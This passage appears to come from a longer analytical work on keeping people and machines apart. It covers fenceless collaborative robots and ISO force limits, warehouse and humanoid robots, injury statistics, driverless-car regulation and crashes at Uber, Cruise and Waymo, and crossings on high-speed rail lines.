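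The change came that December in an official notice, which Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2013) summarised in a leaflet. The ordinance requires a fence only where contact with the robot could endanger a worker, so an employer could omit the fence after assessing the robot and finding no such danger. An employer could also omit it if the robot was designed, built and installed to the 2011 ISO standards, with a technical file and a signed declaration to prove it.

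Under the leaflet's tests, a worker was unlikely to be trapped if, for example, the arm always stayed at least 500 millimetres from nearby structures, or if a trapped person could push it away by hand with the power off. For force and energy, the leaflet referred to limits that ISO was still debating. Japan therefore allowed fenceless robots more than two years before those limits existed, although employers still had to assess the force themselves.

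South Korea also exempts robots from its fence rule if they meet recognised standards, as Hyundai Robotics' *Rules on Occupational Safety and Health Standards* shows. Taiwan's OSHA linked its rule change to a shrinking workforce and requires employers to write a safety assessment report first.

### Four ways to share a workspace

*Be on guard for cobot safety* (Robinson, 2023), by an engineer at the testing company TÜV SÜD, describes the four collaborative methods that the 2011 standard offered.

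With a monitored stop, the robot halts when a person enters the shared space and stays still until the person leaves. EWI's *Understanding Collaborative Robot Safety* (2018) notes that the motors keep their power, so work resumes quickly. The person and the robot still use the space at different times, but a sensor enforces this instead of a gate.

Hand guiding lets a person lead the arm by its tool. The person must hold a three-position switch in its middle position, so that letting go or clenching in alarm stops the robot.

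Speed and separation monitoring allows the robot and a worker to move at the same time, as long as the robot keeps far enough away to stop before contact. Typically a laser scanner monitors the floor, and the robot slows down or stops as somebody approaches.

Power and force limiting allows contact between robots and people. The arm is light or senses resistance, and its control system keeps the force of any blow or squeeze below a set limit. According to DGUV (2017), such robots can work without fences or light curtains.

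A separation distance is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose a person and a robot are moving towards each other, the person at 1.6 metres a second and the robot at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the robot takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres. The robot travels 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and 0.2 metres while braking. Adding a total of 0.2 metres for sensor error and an outstretched hand gives 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres.

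The distance grows quickly with the robot's speed. The table assumes that the robot brakes equally hard at every speed, so doubling its speed doubles its stopping time and quadruples its braking distance.

| Robot speed | Stopping time | Braking distance | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.01 m | 0.56 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.05 m | 0.78 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.2 m | 1.3 m |
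| 2 m/s | 0.8 s | 0.8 m | 2.64 m |

A fast robot without a fence may therefore need more clear floor than a fenced one, because a steel fence can stand close to the arm and has no detection delay. The unfenced robot will also slow down repeatedly if workers often walk past.

Separation monitoring is also difficult to certify. In 2019, Veo Robotics, an American company, sold its first system for making ordinary industrial robots collaborative. Its chief executive, Patrick Sobalvarro, told Contreras that safety certification took 35 engineers another two years. The company had to rebuild the safety software from scratch to understand every way it could fail.

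### How hard may a robot hit somebody?

ISO's committee had to decide how much force people should have to tolerate when a robot touches them, and it chose the point at which pressure starts to hurt. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured this point in 100 healthy adults by pressing a probe against 29 places on the body, increasing the force until each person reported pain. Pain usually begins well before injury, so a limit based on it leaves some margin.

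*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces some of the resulting force limits, including 140 newtons for the chest, 150 for the upper arm and 180 for the pelvis. These apply when the robot traps a person. The limit for a brief blow is twice as high for most parts of the body, because a body part that can move away absorbs less of the energy.

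Engineers treat the body as a spring to convert a force into a speed. The chest has a stiffness of about 25,000 newtons per metre, so a peak force of 280 newtons corresponds to an energy of 280² ÷ (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. A cricket ball dropped from one metre lands with about the same energy. If the robot's moving parts have an effective mass of 15 kilograms and the person's upper body 40, the combined mass is (15 × 40) ÷ (15 + 40), or 10.9 kilograms. The robot reaches 1.6 joules at about 0.54 metres a second. A robot with an effective mass of 5 kilograms could move at 0.84 metres a second.

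Robots may have to move even more slowly to meet force limits in collision tests. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) tested two collaborative arms against limits of 280 newtons for the first half-second and 140 newtons after that. In some settings one arm, a KUKA iiwa, had to stay at 0.2 to 0.25 metres a second to meet those limits. Padding helped in some cases by spreading out the impact.

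Several organisations have questioned the limits. Robinson reports that Britain's HSE examined a draft in 2012 and thought it paid too little attention to how people behave and how companies organise their work. HSE also pointed out that the criteria for an acceptable collision did not include how often collisions happened. A bump that barely hurts may be tolerable once a year, but a worker bumped once every shift would be bumped 220 times a year.

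The force limits also began with less evidence than their precision suggests. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* traces the earlier values to a literature study and estimated factors. German researchers later swung a pendulum against volunteers' forearms to measure the effects of brief impacts. In 2016, ISO warned that it expected the values to change. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of the constraints, emphasises energy as the basis for judging safety. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) examines how engineers can reach different answers from the same text.

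Even so, inspectors can measure whether a robot meets the limits. British officials never had anything comparable to measure for automatic half-barriers, and nobody yet has for the actions of an AI agent. In the 1984 accident, the robot kept pressing on the operator's chest for many minutes. An arm that met the modern limit for trapping might have hurt him but probably would not have killed him, regardless of how he got past the rail.

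### Slow robots and adjustable limits

In 2016 Østergaard claimed that 80% of Universal Robots' thousands of installations ran without cages, which would leave about a fifth of the best-known collaborative robots caged. The figure comes from the manufacturer's promotional text and doesn't measure how many of the uncaged robots were safe. No independent count seems to exist.

A cage may guard against the tool or the part rather than the arm. OSHA warns in its current manual, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, that even robots that can lift only three kilograms can do very dangerous jobs. Østergaard made the same point about an arm that holds a blowtorch one day and a soft suction cup the next.

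Low speed is the other common problem. *Robots and COVID-19* (2020) reports that the collaborative standards led to conservative speeds of under 250 millimetres a second. For example, a robot might carry a part one metre, return, and spend four seconds gripping and releasing. At one metre a second, each cycle takes six seconds, so the robot moves 600 parts an hour. At 250 millimetres a second, each cycle takes 12 seconds and output falls to 300. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) concludes that for faster work, separation monitoring or a traditional barrier will often remain the better choice.

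A firm that finds its collaborative robot too slow has an incentive to raise its speed limit. It can do this legitimately, with a new risk assessment, or somebody can change the setting without one. Universal Robots' arms had eight adjustable safety functions, including speed, force and power. A robot with its force limit set too high looks the same as it did before, so the change is harder to notice than an open gate or a missing fence panel.

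As a partial solution, OSHA's manual describes how employers can record a checksum, a short code calculated from the safety settings, and compare it at each inspection. A different code means the settings have changed. This takes less work than walking around a factory to count open gates, but it works only if someone makes the comparison. The manual also lists time pressure as a source of robot hazards.

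However, a collaborative robot may give workers less reason to bypass its safeguards. In the German survey of defeated safeguards, people bypassed light beams and pressure mats much less often than gates. Neither that survey nor the robot standards show whether people would also bypass a force limit less often if it halved production.

### Robots among warehouse staff

Amazon did something similar on a much larger scale. In 2012 it paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, whose low, wheeled robots slide under shelves and carry them to workers. The robots ran on a fenced floor while people stood at stations around the edge. This layout saved workers many miles of walking and let the robots move without having to detect people.

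But items fell off the shelves and robots broke down, so some people still had to enter the robots' area. They first closed off part of the floor to the robots. By early 2019, Amazon had also introduced a vest with a transmitter that made nearby robots slow down and steer away. In 2022, it announced Proteus, a robot that moves carts of packages and uses its own sensors to travel among employees. Amazon presented the robot's main advance as not needing a restricted area.

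Separating robots from people on the old floor also changed the work outside the fence. When robots bring shelves to workers, the workers don't walk between picks, so each can lift, twist and reach many more times an hour. Neither a fence nor a better collision sensor can prevent back strain from those movements.

### Humanoids and the problem of stopping

Early humanoid robots have worked behind fences, though their makers particularly want to avoid them because the robots are meant to fit into workplaces built for people. Agility Robotics' two-legged Digit began paid work in 2024 at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, where it moved plastic boxes in an area separated from staff.

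Nearly every robot safeguard relies on stopping the robot. An arm bolted to the floor is usually safest with its motors off and its brakes on, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. If it weighs 65 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, the fall releases about 570 joules, more than 350 times the energy in the chest example. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but less than 1% of it would be enough to exceed the limit.

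A humanoid robot has to keep its balance, so it needs a controlled way to stop, such as sitting down, and people have to stay farther away than its arms can reach. ISO has begun a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots of this kind. It was still a draft in 2025, so customers were once again using a new type of robot before the standard for it was finished.

### Have injuries gone up or down?

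Known deaths from robots are rare. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 in 26 years. About four-fifths involved stationary robots, and in many cases the victim was doing maintenance. Sanderson and colleagues had predicted this pattern from five deaths in 1986.

Serious injuries are more common. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, examined reports that American employers must file after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. They found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. The 54 with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and fractures of the head or torso. The 23 with mobile robots caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. These reports leave out most minor injuries and many states that run their own safety programmes.

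Neither study can give an accident rate for collaborative applications, because nobody has counted the hours people spend beside them. Two of the 77 accidents would be a good record if only 5% of robots worked without fences, and a very good one if people also spent most of their time near robots with those few machines.

Robots may also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous jobs. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health*, compared American areas with different exposure to industrial robots. Areas with one standard deviation more exposure had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. Most of those robots stood behind fences, so the comparison is evidence for the safety benefits of automation but very little evidence about people and robots sharing a workspace.

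The warehouse evidence is less favourable. In a 2020 investigation for the news organisation Reveal, the journalist Will Evans obtained Amazon's internal injury records for 2016 to 2019. Serious injuries were about 50% more common at robotic warehouses than at conventional ones. Amazon disputed that the records showed its warehouses were unsafe. The robotic warehouses may have differed from the others in size, products or how carefully staff recorded injuries.

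Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, tried to separate the effect of the robots from such differences. They found that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than conventional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries. This makes sense if robots remove some of the heavy and hazardous work and speed up the rest. The finding on severe injuries is hard to reconcile with Reveal's figure, though part of the gap may exist because Reveal counted injuries that led only to lighter duties as serious.

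Both comparisons were between warehouses with and without robots. Most of the robots ran on fenced floors, still separated from workers, so the extra injuries can't be blamed on removing the fence.

None of these studies isolates the effect of removing fences. To do that, researchers would need to follow the same robots doing the same jobs before and after a factory removed its fences, and count the hours that people spent nearby. Florida's horn bans gave railway regulators a similar before-and-after comparison by accident. Many factories have switched from fenced to fenceless robots since 2008, but they usually bought a different robot, ran it more slowly and gave it lighter work at the same time.

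## How did driverless vehicles come to share the road with people?

Britain's red-flag law, which Esben Østergaard compared to the force limits on robots, was older than the car. Parliament passed it in 1865 to control traction engines, heavy steam machines that hauled loads along ordinary roads and frightened horses. Each engine needed a crew of at least three. One had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and drivers, help with their horses and signal the engine to stop when necessary. The speed limit was 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns, so at that distance people had at least 30 seconds' notice.

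In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag requirement and let the person walking ahead of a vehicle come as close as 20 yards. By the 1890s, French and German firms were making light motor vehicles, which British owners could legally drive only at walking pace behind a pedestrian. People who hoped to build and sell cars wanted the rule gone, as did enthusiasts such as Sir David Salomons, who held an exhibition of motor vehicles at Tunbridge Wells in 1895. The Locomotives on Highways Act 1896 exempted vehicles under three tons from the rule, and officials set a new speed limit of 12 mph.

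There was a reasonable case for treating light vehicles differently, since a one-ton car at 12 mph has slightly less kinetic energy than a ten-ton engine at 4 mph. But the Act replaced the person walking ahead with a bell or similar device, which gave much less notice and left people to get out of the way on their own. On 17 August 1896, three days after the Act received royal assent, a car giving demonstration rides at Crystal Palace killed Bridget Driscoll. Historians usually count her as the first pedestrian killed by a car in Britain.

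### Lanes of their own

In their first large attempt to automate driving, American engineers planned to separate the cars again. In 1991 Congress asked for a prototype automated highway by 1997, and a group that included General Motors, California's transport department and several universities set out to build one. In August 1997, eight Buicks followed a line of magnets along closed carpool lanes near San Diego, traveling at 65 mph about 21 feet apart.

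The main argument for giving driverless cars their own lanes was capacity. A group of eight cars, each 5 metres long and 6.5 metres apart, takes up 85.5 metres. With 60 metres between groups, a lane at 65 mph carries about 5,700 cars an hour, compared with roughly 2,000 when people drive. The gain disappears if human drivers can cut into the gaps. A closed lane would also keep out pedestrians and cyclists, so the cars would have far less to recognise.

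Automated lanes were hard to introduce because nobody would buy an automated car before the lanes existed, and nobody wanted to pay for lanes before there were cars to use them. Even with the lanes, drivers would have had to steer from their homes to the highway. The federal government soon stopped funding the programme. At the same demonstration, a team from Carnegie Mellon University had shown vehicles that sensed the traffic around them and needed no magnets. Google took this approach when it began its self-driving car project, now called Waymo, in 2009. It could start with a few cars on existing roads but, unlike a mine owner, couldn't close those roads to everyone else.

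### Taking the person out of the car

Developers who tested in ordinary traffic put a safety operator in the driver's seat to watch the car and take over when it made a mistake. This was closer to separation by authority than to physical separation, because the car could drive near people, but only while somebody was ready to overrule it. An operator also costs about as much as a taxi driver, so a company that never removes the operator will have higher costs than an ordinary taxi company.

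California's Department of Motor Vehicles required a permit for each stage of removing the driver. In December 2016 it cancelled the registrations of 16 Uber cars that were testing in San Francisco without a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Arizona did not ask companies to apply. The state's 2015 order required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct the car's movement if necessary.

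| Step | Arizona | California |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with an operator | Allowed without an application | Permit required from 2014 |
| Testing with nobody in the car | Allowed in 2015; written statement required from March 2018 | Permit available from April 2018; Waymo received the first that October |
| Driverless rides for the public | Waymo, from 2020 | Cruise, from 2022, at night; Cruise and Waymo all day in San Francisco from August 2023 |
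| Public rides on freeways (motorways) | Waymo, from November 2025 | Waymo, from November 2025; the DMV barred them in November 2026 |
| Heavy trucks | TuSimple ran one without a driver in December 2021 | Excluded by the 2018 rules; the DMV proposed permits in April 2025 |

Arizona required a written statement from companies unless they kept a person in the car. The company had to confirm, among other things, that the car met federal standards and could reach a safe state if its system failed. NTSB found that the state had no process for checking whether the statements were accurate.

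California also loosened its limits, though more gradually. Its utilities commission decides who may charge passengers. In June 2022 the commission let Cruise, which General Motors owned, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and at up to 30 mph. In August 2023 it allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge at any hour throughout the city. The fire department objected because it had recorded dozens of cases in which driverless cars got in its way.

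People still help make some decisions for cars that have no operator. Waymo's staff respond remotely to requests from its cars, but do not steer them. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and so many cars requested confirmation at once that staff could not keep up. Some cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo later said that it had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that it was changing the software so that cars could proceed more decisively in a power cut. People who approve an AI agent's actions can also become a bottleneck.

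### Five point six seconds in Tempe

In the autumn of 2017, while Waymo was starting to run cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat, Uber cut the crews in its test cars from two people to one. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

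With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to then suppress braking for one second, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but nothing alerted the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to lessen an impact. The software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

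The operator had spent five of the previous six seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering and prevent the crash.

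### The layers Uber removed

In the original two-person crew, the driver watched the road and the second operator recorded events on a laptop. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that the second operator called out road signs and identified abnormal driving. Uber then installed a tablet and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that the tablet made recording simple enough for the driver to do, and that the change let it run more test cars.

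The cut from two operators to one is the clearest case of pressure to produce in the Tempe record. The NTSB concluded that it removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. A second operator would also probably have noticed a colleague watching television.

Uber had different reasons for disabling Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought the two sets of radar could interfere with each other because they used the same frequencies, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between commands from two systems. Those were real engineering problems, but Uber did not fully replace the functions it had switched off.

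Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its standard braking system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

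Uber also had a camera facing each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even these occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber's written policy called for dismissal, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It had no record of anyone checking the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017.

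She would not have learned from experience that anything was wrong. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. At 11.2 miles a lap, that comes to about 560,000 miles without a death. By the same arithmetic as before, that record rules out, with 95% confidence, only death rates worse than about one in 190,000 miles. American drivers as a whole had about one death every 90 million miles.

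The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment. Uber had relied on a single person's attention as the last safeguard, although research from aviation and industry had already shown that people are bad at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails, and get worse as the machine improves.

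### What came back after Tempe and after Cruise

Uber stopped testing everywhere the next day, and Arizona suspended the company's testing a week later. Uber resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. Two people sat in each car, a camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. Volvo's braking stayed on, because Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed.

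These changes were thorough and suggest that the earlier problems could have been solved, but they applied only to Uber. Arizona left its rules for other developers in place, and Waymo kept testing driverless cars nearby. In November 2019 the NTSB was still recommending that Arizona require developers to apply for permission and submit a plan for managing inattentive operators. Uber sold its self-driving unit about a year later. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

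The Cruise collision happened on 2 October 2023, less than two months after California lifted the limits on paid rides. A human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and its normal response to a side collision was to move out of traffic. A human driver would very likely have stayed put, or at least got out to look.

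Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Officials said Cruise had not initially shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. It then stopped driverless operations across the country. In 2024 it resumed driving in Phoenix, first with human drivers and then with operators supervising the software, but that December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, and they never again carried passengers without a driver.

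In both cases, the restrictions applied to one company and outlasted its independent programme. Waymo kept its permits after the Cruise collision and soon expanded. After Hixon, by contrast, officials changed the requirements for automatic crossings in general. Restricting one company makes sense if its own conduct was the problem, as it largely was at Uber, but it lets a competitor with the same weakness keep operating until it has its own accident.

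### Trucks, and people back in the cab

Long-distance freight gives companies an even stronger reason to remove the driver. American rules generally limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving before a 10-hour break, while a driverless truck needs to stop only for fuel, inspections and loading. The hazard is also greater, because a fully loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds and, at the same speed, has about 16 times the kinetic energy of a 5,000-pound car.

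Aurora, which had bought Uber's self-driving unit, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Texas then required no special permit, although legislators passed a law that year requiring state authorisation. Within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, which was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora said that the person would only observe and was not needed for safety. No regulator or accident had prompted the change. Paccar may have asked for it because it would share the blame for a crash without receiving most of the savings.

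Federal rules had also assumed that someone would be in the cab, because they require the driver of a broken-down truck to put warning triangles on the road. Regulators refused to exempt Aurora and Waymo in 2024, then gave Aurora a temporary waiver in October 2025 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Beacons are quicker and keep people out of traffic, but triangles placed further back give approaching drivers more notice, a tradeoff much like that of replacing the walker with a bell.

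Tesla has both increased and reduced human supervision of its robotaxis. It launched the service in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in the passenger seat, and a few months later moved the monitor to the driver's seat for highway trips. In January 2026 it began running some cars with no monitor inside. Tesla does not publish the figures outsiders would need to judge whether removing the monitor was justified.

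### How safe are the cars without drivers?

Waymo does publish its driverless mileage, so its record is much easier to judge. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the best independent study, produced for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Until June 2025, driverless car companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. To make the crash counts comparable, the researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies and kept the 159 for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

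Waymo uses a different method for its own comparison. It counts only crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and it raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2021 to December 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Comparison group | All drivers in the same urban areas | All drivers in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives |
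| Roads left out | Freeways | Freeways |
| Main result | 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, or 68% fewer | 82% fewer crashes with any injury |
| Severe crashes | No deaths at Waymo | 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, about 3 against an expected 58 |

Two methods with different weaknesses both found a large gap, and a few wrong judgments about which crashes to count are unlikely to explain it. Still, the size of the benefit depends on the comparison. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In San Francisco, the human figures covered the whole region, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city. Other differences favoured Waymo. Nearly half of its crashes were on roads with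 limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and 31 of its 64 crashed cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

Empty cars also complicate crash rates per mile. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If half of the miles in the IIHS study were empty, Waymo had about 2.5 crashes for every million miles with a passenger aboard. That is still below the human rate of 4.06, but by much less. Ordinary taxis would be a fairer comparison because they also drive empty, but no public figures exist for them.

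Deaths are harder to assess because human drivers in the study were involved in a fatal crash only about once every 45 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have had about a one in three chance of driving Waymo's 50 million miles without one. Waymo's larger total is much more informative about serious injuries, but at the human rate it would include only about six fatal crashes.

Critics mostly object to using human drivers as the benchmark, rather than to the arithmetic. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar far too low, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledged that beating it does not make a car "safe", since the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. By contrast, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association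 of state highway safety officials, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

The average driver is the right comparison for deciding whether a driverless taxi makes the streets safer today, but it is less useful for finding faults that people rarely have. The total number of crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. In Los Angeles, Waymo's crashes tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

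### Recalls and a freeway ban

Several of those unusual faults appeared in 2025 and 2026. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses, once while a student was still in the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), shows that this happened because the software prioritized moving out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for the bus. As at Cruise, a preference for keeping traffic moving had overridden a reason to stop.

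Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. The district told regulators about five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made changes to fix the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Regulators were also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, Palyekar reported for Reuters. The child had minor injuries.

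Waymo brought back some restrictions itself. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles after an empty car drove onto a flooded road in April 2026 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road*, 2026). While engineers worked on a permanent fix, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads likely to flood, according to a filing published by NHTSA (2026).

Freeways were a more persistent problem. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving because cars had been entering closed construction zones, according to another filing from NHTSA (2026). In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to an updated filing from NHTSA (2026). Less than five months later, the DMV barred its robotaxis from California's freeways. The department said three had driven into construction zones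 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. The recalls covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem. It was still developing a fix in late November, and its cars kept running without drivers on city streets.

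### Was removing the driver erosion?

Uber removed the second operator, disabled a braking system and gave up most of the value of its cameras while its software still could not reliably recognise somebody crossing the road. It did not show that the remaining operator could make up for these losses. Each change had a sensible explanation, as Rasmussen would have expected, but only the removal of the second operator clearly came from a wish to get more testing done.

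Waymo's replacement of drivers with software on city streets now looks much more justified. Its cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers do, according to an independent count. Safety operators rank low in the hierarchy of controls because they get bored, which should be less of a problem for software. Putting an operator back in every car would be expensive and might prevent few crashes, though an operator would probably stop for a school bus if the software did not.

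However, regulators allowed driverless vehicles on the road well before the evidence of their safety was in. In 2020, the year Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public, it drove only 74,000 miles there without a driver. It would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. No developer could have met that standard in advance, so regulators had to choose between relying on tests and simulations and letting developers test the vehicles among the public. Starting with a small fleet on slower streets limited the harm if the judgment was wrong.

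The case for driverless cars on freeways is much weaker. Waymo extended its service to faster roads, found a fault, declared it fixed, and within months had to recall the cars for a similar fault. Its good record on city streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways, because both comparisons with human drivers exclude freeway driving.

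## Where has separation held, and why?

In railway crossings, robot cells and driverless cars, people and machines all ended up mixing again. These three cases alone can't establish that separation always gives way, just as a study of bankrupt companies can't show how many companies fail.

Many separation regimes have lasted without attracting much attention. Washing machines still lock their doors, and electricity companies still fence their substations. Even at railway crossings, the old regime partly survived. In 2009, Britain still had far more crossings with manned or camera-watched barriers than with half-barriers. The German safety professionals estimated that people had left the safeguards alone on nearly three-quarters of machines. To find out what makes separation last, we need to compare the regimes that eroded with some that did not.

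### Railways too fast for crossings

American rules on road crossings depend on train speed. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Safety Standards* of 1998 added specific requirements for high-speed lines. The current regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Automotive or railroad crossings at grade*, bans crossings on the two fastest classes of track, where trains exceed 125 mph. Between 110 and 125 mph, a railway may keep a crossing only if the regulator has approved its barrier system and every part of it is working.

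European rules have stated the duty more generally. The European Union's 2008 standard for high-speed infrastructure, published by EUR-Lex, required railways to prevent access to high-speed lines and to control the risk of people or vehicles getting onto them. New rules replaced it in 2015. *Safety measures to be taken at level crossings* (2005), guidance from the international railway union UIC, covers lines where trains run at 120 to 200 km/h and argues for limiting the number of crossings on them. It isn't law, but its upper speed, 124 mph, is almost exactly the American limit.

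The Federal Railroad Administration's *Highway-Rail Grade Crossing Guidelines for High-Speed Passenger Rail* (2009) explain why speed matters at crossings. Drivers find a very fast train hard to see, and it arrives too soon for its horn to be much use. A heavy lorry or farm machine on the track could derail it. Crossings are also the risk a railway can least control, because it doesn't control the road traffic. The regulator wanted to act before an accident happened, and wrote that "waiting for the first event to happen is a sure formula for failure".

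Higher speeds strengthen the case for separation because braking distance rises with the square of speed. The express took about 1,500 yards to stop from 85 mph. With equally good brakes, a train at 205 mph would need about 8,700 yards, or five miles. A planned line between Houston and Dallas would run trains at up to 205 mph on its own track, with no crossings (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020). Its design copies Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen.

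Suppose an engineer built a crossing on such a line and protected it with signals, as the Victorians did. The road would have to close before the train came within five miles, which is nearly a minute and a half away. If lowering the barriers and checking the road took another half-minute, each train would close the road for about two minutes. With ten trains an hour in each direction, the road would be shut for about 40 minutes of every hour, unless some closures overlapped.

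A bridge therefore saves everybody time. The wish to keep traffic moving, which was an argument against the gates on ordinary lines, is an argument for separation on a high-speed line.

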